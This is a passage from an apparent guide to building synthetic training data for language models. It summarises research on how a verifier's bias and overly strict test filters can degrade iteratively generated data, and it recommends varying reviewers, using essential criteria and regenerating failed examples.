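### The pull towards the verifier's own bias

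A checker's bias can do more damage when a model trains on whatever the checker accepts. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, the analysis by Yi and colleagues described earlier, works out how this happens in linear regression. The correct weights are θ*, while the verifier judges data by its own weights θ_c. It accepts a response y to an input x if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

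where r controls how strict the verifier is and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias Δ is the distance between θ* and θ_c. In each round, the current model generates data, the verifier filters it, and a new model fits what remains.

After k rounds, the model's expected squared distance from θ_c is at most ρ^(2k) times its initial value, plus a term for sampling noise, where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the correlation between judges). If ρ is 0.8, for example, the first term falls to 11% of its initial value after five rounds. If the number of accepted examples per round keeps growing, the noise term shrinks to zero and the model converges to θ_c, where its squared error is Δ². The loop improves on the first model, which was trained on real data, only if Δ² is smaller than that model's squared error.

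In a simulation with eight weights and 100 real data points, one round of filtered data improved the model when the verifier's bias was small and made it worse when the bias was large. Over 60 rounds, a verifier with bias Δ = 1 pulled the model's weights to the verifier's own, while an unbiased verifier kept improving the model.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the verifier was a second model that kept the 10% of new images it rated most realistic. Yi and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the score improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.2 after 40 rounds. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.6. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off earlier or even got worse. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the initial set of only 500 real images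 and partly to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were harder to generate.

They also trained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only the 12.5% of summaries that best matched human-written ones. Scores rose and then stabilised, but without filtering they stayed near the starting level.

The theorem does not apply directly to example expansion, where the generator may never retrain. But reviewers can have a similar effect if they approve examples that fit their own reading of the principles and those examples become the next parents. Yi and colleagues assume a verifier that never changes, but a team can vary its reviewers. After every round or two, someone who knows the principles but has not worked on the set should judge a random sample of accepted examples against the written text.

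### Checks that discard good examples

Stricter checking can also make a set worse, because checkers tend to wrongly reject difficult examples more often than easy ones. Suppose a script requires approval from four judges, and each wrongly rejects 5% of correct easy examples and 30% of correct hard ones. If these mistakes are independent, 81% of the correct easy examples survive but only 24% of the correct hard ones. If hard examples made up 20% of the correct examples before checking, they would make up 7% afterward.

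*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* found this problem in programming data. Its experiments trained a seven-billion-parameter model, always on 70,000 generated solutions, and varied the tests a solution had to pass. Requiring two tests instead of one raised the model's accuracy by three points. Requiring more than two lowered it again, as the filter removed a growing share of the hard problems. In a separate comparison, training data with twice as many hard problems as easy ones gave results six points better than data with the reverse ratio.

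Requiring solutions to pass only 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass all, but this depended on the quality of the tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% reduced the score by half a point with simple tests and raised it by about one point with more thorough ones.

A human study of 300 solutions helps explain why the strict filter did badly. Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Correctness still mattered, since models trained on solutions that passed the generated tests scored three points higher than models trained on failing solutions to the same problems.

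For examples of behaviour, the team can separate essential criteria from the rest. A budget for a betting shop should fail if it omits the licence fees, but it can stay if its only flaw is a stiff opening sentence. A 70% pass mark across all criteria would be unsafe, because a response could reach it through good style and still teach the wrong rule.

The script can also retry a failed example instead of deleting it. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out that language models fail most often on rare or counter-intuitive cases, such as a person with a high income who spends little, so discarding every failure removes these cases from the data. Their method first sets the facts of each case, then has a model write the text and checks it against those facts. If they differ, the model is told what the mismatch is and tries again. With models of 70 billion parameters, more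 than 96% of cases eventually succeeded, and the method logged the rest.

In an expansion loop, the script could keep the founder's question about the hearing and prompt the generator for a new response, with a note that the previous one lacks the objections. If several attempts fail, a reviewer can write the response.
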